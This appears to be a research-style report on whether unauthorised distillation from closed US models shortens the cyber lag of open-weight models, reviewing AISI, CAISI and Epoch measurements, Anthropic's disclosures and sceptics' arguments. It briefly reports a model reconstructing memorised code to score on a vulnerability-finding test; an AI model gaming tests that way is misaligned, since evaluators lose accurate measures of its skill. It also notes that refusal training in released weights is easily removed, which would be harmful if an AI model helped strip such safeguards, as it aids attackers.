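# Distillation from frontier models and the cyber lag of open-weight AI

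## What distillation is and how the cyber lag is measured

Distillation is a method of training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Developers have long used it on their own models to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large, expensive one. It became politically contentious when US companies accused Chinese competitors of using American models as teachers without permission. Most leading US developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep their best models closed, so customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Several Chinese developers, including Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

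The dispute is sharpest over hacking. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months on tests of hacking skill. This delay, the cyber lag, gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get comparable help. Whether distillation keeps the lag short depends partly on what a student model can learn from a teacher model, how the lag is measured, and how long it would have been without distillation.

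### Training on answers and training on tests

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. It writes text one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word. At each step, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights, which changes these probabilities.

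Supervised fine-tuning does this with example answers. Take a prompt x and an example answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss reaches zero only if the model would write the example answer with certainty. From thousands of bug reports, for instance, each with a patch that repairs the bug, a model learns to write such patches itself.

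Fine-tuning works the same way whether the example answers come from human programmers or from another model. It is called distillation when a developer sends the bug reports to a stronger model (the teacher), saves the patches it returns and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on them. The developer needs only a customer account, not access to the teacher's weights. Providers of closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. US companies call distillation that breaches such terms a "distillation attack"; the neutral name is "unauthorised distillation".

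Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the answer. For example, a model asked to fix a crashing function might write that the loop reads the first item of a list, that the list can be empty, and that the function needs a check before the loop, and then write the patch. A student model trained on traces learns from this reasoning as well as from the patch.

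Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks needs no example answers. The model attempts a task, an automatic check decides whether the attempt worked, and training makes successful attempts more likely. For example, a model might write fifty patches for a program that fails its test suite. A computer then runs the suite on each patch, and training raises the probability of the few that passed. The developer needs tasks, tests and a great deal of computing power, but no teacher model, so reinforcement learning is the main alternative to distillation as an explanation for the progress of open-weight models.

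In practice, developers combine these methods. A developer may fine-tune a model on a teacher's patches and then train it against tests, or may have the teacher write the tasks and tests. The finished weights don't show which stage produced which skill.

### Why a few months matter

Open weights change who controls a model after release. For example, a bank can run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers to review private code, and Z.ai can neither read the requests nor switch the model off. Criminals can use the model with the same privacy and control.

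A closed provider can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with classifiers, monitoring use, and banning accounts. When a developer releases a model's weights, they include the effects of refusal training but none of the other safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can often reverse the refusal training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer also cannot recall the model, because copies remain on private machines where no one can monitor them.

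The lag that matters to defenders is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and attackers being able to use it without the provider's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this the "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know of a capability, or anticipate it, and when malicious actors can use it in practice. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to search their own systems for flaws that attackers will later be able to find.

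Anthropic used the buffer deliberately in 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, the open-weight successor to GLM-5.2, could build such exploits too. They write for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model also helps defenders. By their account, the buffer had lasted less than six months.

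### Turning test scores into months

The usual calculation starts from an open-weight model and looks backwards:

lag = D − T

Here D is the date of the open-weight release and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page with data from June 2026, calculates this lag for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general score for language models. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level.

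At that time, however, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is the time since closed models reached GLM-5.2's June score. Nobody can measure how long open-weight models will take to reach 60 until one does. The lag can be short even when the gap in scores is large, especially just after closed models have made a big advance. They made one on cyber tasks in April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest gains since its testing began, in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

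### AISI's measurement of July 2026

AISI gave the models two kinds of test. Its narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), attacking websites, or cryptography. AISI used 70 of the suite's 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared the average success rates.

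GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February 2026. The models performed similarly at all four difficulty levels, so easy tasks alone do not explain the match. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also ran all 96 tasks with a much higher limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

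The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of four subnets and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI measured the average number of steps completed for a given number of tokens.

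The open-weight models did less well on this network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the strongest closed model on cyber tasks even when it was new. By the formula above, V4-Pro's lag here is about seven months or more, which is not very clear from AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months.

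AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few of them. The step count also doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalised for setting off alerts, so success on them does not prove that a model could succeed against a well-defended organisation.

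The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices a 100-million-token run on a range cost roughly $85 for either Opus model, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared prices on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Pair | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
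| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

These are list prices, and the real costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. Still, the price gap of about 45 to 1 in the second row matters for interpreting the lag, because AISI gave every model the same number of attempts, while an attacker on a budget could buy dozens of attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

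AISI also notes that it did not tune its setup to the open-weight models, so it probably underrates them slightly. Such tuning can matter. In earlier work for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI raised a leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the instructions and tools around it. Refusals hardly affected the results, since only V4-Pro declined a few tasks, and repeated attempts got past that. The July comparison covers closed frontier models only up to February, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps.

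The apparent shortening of the lag drew the most attention. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The evidence for a shorter lag is fairly good on the narrow tasks, where both 2026 models were five months or less behind. It is weaker on the ranges, where the best open-weight model was still almost seven months behind, which is within the 2025 estimate.

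### Other readings of the same gap

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and finished on 8 July. CAISI (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its narrow tasks. In its full assessment, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

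Estimates of the cyber lag for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, differ by two or three months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part, estimated a lag of around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on the Cyber ECI, the research organisation's combined score for cyber tests. The difference between the two estimates is about as large as the whole narrowing of the lag that AISI reported between 2025 and 2026.

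Tests used to measure the lag can reward memory as well as skill. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the testers changed without being very good at finding flaws. Irregular had seen the same in closed models, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and it is unclear whether this makes the lag look larger or smaller.

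For general ability, as opposed to cyber skills, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate uses its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the latest date at which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, it recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations.

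That test is lenient. If Epoch requires the open-weight model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), and Epoch compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch also gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. The first problem affects AISI's cyber tests less, because the institute does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. The second still applies, because a lag measured from a closed model's release leaves out any months the company used the model internally before then.

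Epoch puts the general lag at four months, up from three in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. Over the same period, AISI's figures show open-weight models gaining on cyber tasks. The testers also disagree on which lag is longer. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on overall ability and with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on cyber, so the cyber lag is two months shorter. Epoch finds a longer lag on cyber, at six to seven months. Part of the difference between Epoch's two figures may come from its lenient rule for the general lag, since a stricter rule gives six months.

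### What "shortening" the lag means

To claim that distillation shortens the cyber lag is to compare two quantities:

shortening = L₀ − L

L is the lag that testers observe. L₀ is what the lag would have been if open-weight developers had not trained on the outputs of closed models. Suppose L is four months. If L₀ is twelve months, distillation shortened the time defenders had by eight months, and stopping it could restore much of that time for future models. If L₀ is five months, distillation shortened it by one month, and even a perfect ban would change little.

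Nobody has observed L₀, the lag without distillation, because there is no comparable AI industry whose developers had the same talent and chips but no stronger models to train on. The 6-to-10-month lag of 2025 can't be used as L₀, because developers were already training on stronger models' outputs well before then. Outsiders also can't compare open-weight models trained with distillation to those trained without it, because developers seldom publish a full account of their training data.

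The definition also leaves open what to compare distillation against. One option is the same training run with the teacher's outputs removed and everything else unchanged. The student would then probably be a good deal worse, so distillation would appear to shorten the lag by a lot. The other option is a run in which the developer spent its money and effort on something else, such as more reinforcement learning or examples from human programmers. Distillation would then appear to shorten the lag by less. The second comparison is the one that matters for policy, since a developer that loses access to a teacher will try other methods, but it is harder to estimate. Both comparisons also require deciding whether a student counts as distilled if it trains on another open-weight model that was itself distilled from a closed one.

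L is also uncertain, ranging from four to seven months depending on the test, so the shortening would be uncertain by three months even if L₀ were known exactly.

People who disagree about distillation are making different guesses about L₀. Some think distillation is what keeps open-weight models close behind, which implies that L₀ is much longer than L, while others credit the developers' own training, especially reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and think L₀ is barely longer than L. A third view is that the answer depends on the task. On this view, distillation would save a student months on ordinary coding and on hacking tasks that mostly require good coding, but almost no time on the hardest exploit work. This view fits a joint UK–US test in which, as the news site The Decoder reported, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

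## The view that distillation is what keeps open-weight models close behind

The case that distillation keeps the lag well below L₀, the lag without distillation, rests mainly on accusations by Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. The fullest company statement is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory (2026) that accuses Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that works on technological competition with China, followed in October with a report and an online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

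Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. A model's outputs carry its skills, so a developer can acquire those skills by training on them. Anthropic asserts this. So does the industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).
2. Chinese developers have collected the outputs of American models at scale and without permission. Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA, CISA and FBI all assert this, and SCSP repeats Anthropic's figures.
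3. The outputs make up for computing power that US export controls deny to those developers. Anthropic asserts this. The three agencies make the related claim that distillation shortens development and cuts its cost.
4. The developers release the resulting models openly, so the skills spread to anyone who downloads them. Anthropic and SCSP both make this point.
5. The American provider's safeguards do not come with the skills. Anthropic asserts this. The White House goes further: its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in April that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", as ASIS International reports.

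If all five premises are true, attackers get capable models sooner than they otherwise would, and without the provider's safeguards. But the premises are about AI skills in general, and the conclusion that the cyber lag is shorter is mostly an inference, since nobody has observed L₀.

### How outputs could replace computing power

The view appeals largely because it would explain how Chinese models stay close behind American ones despite a shortage of chips. The US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. If computing power mattered as much as American developers think, the lag should be longer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes China's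 shortage of computing power as large and growing, and treats distillation as one of the ways around it. Anthropic likewise says Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argued in an interview for Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that staying ahead increasingly depends on reinforcement learning, and that distillation lets a competitor extract what that training produced. A model in training may write dozens of patches for every few that pass, and its developer pays for the computation behind all of them, on many thousands of tasks. Once the model has learned to get the patch right most of the time, a competitor can buy a single working answer, keep it, and train later models on it.

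On this account, distillation would reduce the need for computing power without removing it. Anthropic says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, presumably because the student model still has to be trained. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* concludes that countering distillation would help the government get the most out of export controls.

How much skill passes to the student is harder to establish. The Frontier Model Forum writes that distillation moves capabilities to smaller models "with minimal performance loss". But that claim covers distillation in general, including by developers who distil their own models and can use everything inside the teacher, whereas a competitor gets only the text that the provider sends back. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is more relevant. It says Anthropic's own research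 found significant gains in coding, data analysis, reasoning and agentic work (multi-step tasks in which a model uses software tools), from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. However, it gives no test scores and does not name the student models, so readers can't tell whether the gains amount to one month of progress or ten.

### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. On 23 February it reported that three Chinese developers had got access anyway, through resellers running networks of fraudulent accounts. Together they had made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic gave this breakdown:

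| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic attributed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
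| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, using and coordinating tools | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the public product roadmap |

Anthropic also used IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It said it had high confidence in each attribution.

Some of the requests produced answers for supervised fine-tuning, and others produced tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude for grades, which could serve as the reward.

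MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made under 1%. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that MiniMax valued the newest outputs, though it doesn't show how much MiniMax's model improved. A developer that starts distilling a new model within a day has a better chance of staying close behind. Klein told Fox News that the three developers' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic could not quantify them precisely.

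The reported facts are also a company's judgment about its own customers. In her Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner was careful to describe the 16 million exchanges as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts", and the offence as a breach of contract (Toner, 2026).

### The September figure of nearly 200 million

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic gave counts for five developers:

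| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. The press rounded the figure to "nearly 200 million", as in Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Some of the increase may come from better detection. Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of it. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, made Claude write out its reasoning, and saved the traces to fine-tune its Qwen models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's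 *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of extracting about 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). That count covered 22 April to 5 June, so it overlaps with the September count and shouldn't be added to it.

The number of new training examples is probably well below the total of 190 million. Moonshot and DeepSeek made many of their requests by forwarding their own customers' questions to Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot showed customers Claude's answers as if its own model had written them, and saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. But Anthropic can only count the requests it detects, and its counts leave out conversations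 that developers bought from others. It says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

### The advisory and the SCSP report

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim about reliance on distillation, calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategy of six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai). They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say distillation brings significantly shorter development timelines and lower costs.

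If the "core" claim were true, L₀ would be very long. But the agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and scale alone can't establish it. Billions of tokens is very little compared with the trillions used in the first, general stage of a large model's training, but a lot compared with the example answers developers use for fine-tuning, so distilled data could still matter a great deal at that stage. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need to know what else the companies trained on and how much worse the models would have been without American outputs.

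The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The error may be in the dates and not in the list of models, but it is a reason to be less confident in the details.

Officials have not always claimed as much. In April Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). When the advisory came out, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the campaigns "threaten to close the gap", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. His warning is about the future and is compatible with distillation having made only a modest difference so far.

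SCSP is more cautious about cause. It acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that benchmark data cannot separate them from gains due to distillation. It reports at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, but it takes these totals from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so they are not independent evidence. SCSP also says that nobody has independently verified the counts.

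On SCSP's own chart, which uses approximate values from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to roughly 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to roughly 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before, or only just after, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns. The gap then widened in a year when, by the agencies' account, at least four of the six companies were distilling. Distillation could still be what keeps the Chinese models close if earlier distillation went undetected, or if the gap would otherwise have widened more, but the chart provides no evidence for either possibility.

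### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's evidence is in its own logs, and the agencies have not published the records behind their claims. OpenAI disclosed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models automatically, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. But as of February, OpenAI had not given a detailed explanation like Anthropic's, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* pointed out.

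Chinese publications are the best public evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published the results in November. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries the report, which describes three papers that anyone can look up:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
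- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and trained a smaller model on the plans.

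Reuters had already found similar work in August, in more than 80 papers and patent applications, some of them from institutions linked to the Chinese military, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

These documents show that Chinese researchers train on American outputs and publish the method. They are much weaker evidence that leading open-weight models depend on distillation. The examples are small next to Anthropic's counts, and two of the three involve smaller models. None of the three papers is about hacking. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations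 called it one factor among several.

It is easy to confirm that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release their models openly, and those models are used well beyond China. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford, cites an analysis that found Russian military developers adapting Qwen and DeepSeek models for use in Ukraine. But Alibaba, which accounts for most of Anthropic's September total, has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max.

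### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of distillation. Cheaper Chinese models are gaining users as both firms pursue trillion-dollar valuations in stock-market debuts, and the accusations have raised the possibility of US bans on those models, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Anthropic has also consistently supported export restrictions, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Rapid Chinese progress weakens the case for those restrictions by suggesting that they don't work, unless the progress comes from copying.

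This interest does not make the disclosures false. Anthropic had to admit that its defences let through well over a hundred million requests, which a company is unlikely to invent. The interest is a stronger reason to doubt the interpretation (how much the copying helped) than the counts.

The US government can use the findings to justify tighter chip controls and sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July. SCSP has no model to sell, but its purpose is to protect the American lead, and its founder, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google, which has made its own distillation accusations. The accused companies have an equally obvious interest in denial, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

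### From general skill to the cyber lag

The most direct evidence about hacking concerns Z.ai. Anthropic reports that, before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai researchers built hacking exercises from public data on vulnerabilities. They then used another US company's best model to solve the exercises and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Fasano and colleagues later found that GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits. If Anthropic is right, Z.ai specifically sought hacking skill and used another company's model to try to teach it to its own. But Anthropic does not say how many of these solutions Z.ai trained on or what difference they made, and its own logs do not cover the solving, which took place on a competitor's service.

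Anthropic also says its research shows that distillation from a frontier model can contribute to dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. It attributes this to the student learning general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task, but it published no figures for the claim. Without such an effect, only campaigns like Z.ai's would be relevant to the cyber lag, because Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were largely about agentic tasks and software.

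GLM-5.3 apparently learned to build such exploits without Claude Mythos Preview as a teacher, since Mythos was never on general sale and Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil it. GLM-5.3 may have had another strong teacher. Help Net Security reports that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 was part of April's jump in cyber scores. The public record is also consistent with Z.ai having got there largely through its own reinforcement learning.

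If distillation keeps the lag short, the lag should grow when developers lose access to teacher models. In September, the lag was estimated at three to six months. Anthropic then strengthened its defences in October, and American providers hid more of their models' reasoning. By late November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. But the US government had also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. A longer lag this winter could therefore result from losing access to either teacher models or chips.

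## The view that open-weight developers catch up mainly by their own training

Moonshot AI and several independent researchers think the lag would be nearly as short without distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains of Kimi K3, its July 2026 model. The researchers mostly accept that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but they think this only gives a model a start on a skill, and that most of the progress comes later from reinforcement learning, better model designs and more chips.

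The best-known sceptic is Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects. He too has a stake in the debate, since US developers of open models also train on other models' outputs and he wants the practice to stay legal.

### Why reinforcement learning limits the teacher's role

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, gives the technical argument. Developers use teacher outputs early, in fine-tuning, to give a model a rough grasp of a skill. The big gains come from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which works on the model's own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they contain many steps the model being trained would rarely take. Lambert adds in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that generating a model's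 own attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A developer can't avoid that computation by buying another company's answers.

A teacher is still useful at the start, because a model that never passes a test has no successes to learn from. But DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model can start without a teacher. It trained a version of R1 from a base model (one that has had only the first, general stage of training) by reinforcement learning alone. The Zyphra researcher concedes that this was less efficient and that the result was "slightly wonky". If successes are rare, a developer can also have its model write many answers to each task, fine-tune it on those that pass, and repeat.

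This is good evidence that a teacher isn't necessary, but weaker evidence about how much time a teacher saves, which L₀ depends on. *CoT-Proxy* (2026), a paper on training software agents, cites a project that used reinforcement learning alone for software engineering, but describes fine-tuning on a stronger model's work as cheaper. A cheaper method is often faster for a developer short of chips.

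### How much 150,000 exchanges can do

In February, when Anthropic reported 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, Lambert wrote that this was "only scratching the surface" and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, V4. He guessed that a small team had made the exchanges without the rest of the company knowing much.

The number is small next to a full training set. Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* (2025), K3's predecessor, on 15.5 trillion tokens in the general stage. Lambert estimates 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the other two developers that Anthropic named. At that rate, DeepSeek's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, at most about one part in 4,000 of K2's training text.

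Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, though. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* says they have typically held around a million prompts, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a noticeable share. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into smaller Qwen models. One of these smaller models scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. By volume, then, DeepSeek's exchanges could have taught a good deal. But they were probably shorter than Lambert estimates, since many asked for grades or reworded answers, and DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model of its own. Lambert is probably right about V4, at least for the exchanges that Anthropic caught.

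A small number of exchanges can also have more effect if a developer uses them to grade a model's attempts or create training tasks. The technology writer Ben Thompson argues that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because the strongest American models can grade the student model's attempts. Lambert and Brand reply in *Open models recap*, a July podcast, that a large run has perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts, and that paying a top model to grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have covered less than 1% of those attempts.

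The cost argument is a little weaker than it sounds. At Claude Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token grade costs five cents, so 40 million grades cost $2 million. By comparison, Moonshot raised $2 billion in May. Having the model read the attempts, which can be very long, would cost more than the grades themselves, and the delay might matter more than either expense. A developer can also collect a modest number of grades and use them to train its own grader for the rest. Lambert says DeepSeek may have been doing something like this, but he doubts it had much effect.

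One task from a teacher model can support even more training than one grade, because the student can attempt the task many times. If a teacher wrote 150,000 usable tasks and the student tried each one 50 times, the student would make 7.5 million attempts. Lambert says that finding good prompts, especially ones with a well-designed environment for reinforcement learning, is often the hardest part of the work. A teacher that could do this reliably would therefore be valuable even if the student never copied its answers. How much of this work developers leave to American models is not public.

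Lambert's point about small numbers also applies only to DeepSeek, and only to early 2026. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, and said that much data could meaningfully improve their models. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek in two weeks of July was about 80 times the February figure, though the July count included forwarded customer questions.

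### Why a strong teacher isn't enough

If training on outputs were enough to catch up, anyone could catch up with GLM-5.2 or K3, which are open-weight models that show their reasoning in full. Lambert and Brand point out that this hasn't happened. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Lambert and Brand describe Inkling's scores as decent but short of the frontier.

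They also say that researchers who build open fine-tuning datasets have repeatedly failed to improve them by switching to a stronger teacher. The best such dataset still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model. If an old open-weight teacher does as well as the newest Claude, losing access to Claude matters little.

That result comes from open research groups, and Lambert suspects that Chinese developers have found ways to get better results from stronger teachers. MiniMax's rapid switch to a newly released Claude model suggests that the company expected a stronger teacher to help. The Inkling example shows only that a good teacher isn't sufficient, which is compatible with Chinese developers being further behind without one.

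### Methods, scale and architecture

Developers can also copy ideas without using a rival's model. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI cites this case and notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months despite limited public information. These delays are about as long as the cyber lag. A developer that needed three months to work out a new method and three more to train a model with it would trail by six months even without distillation.

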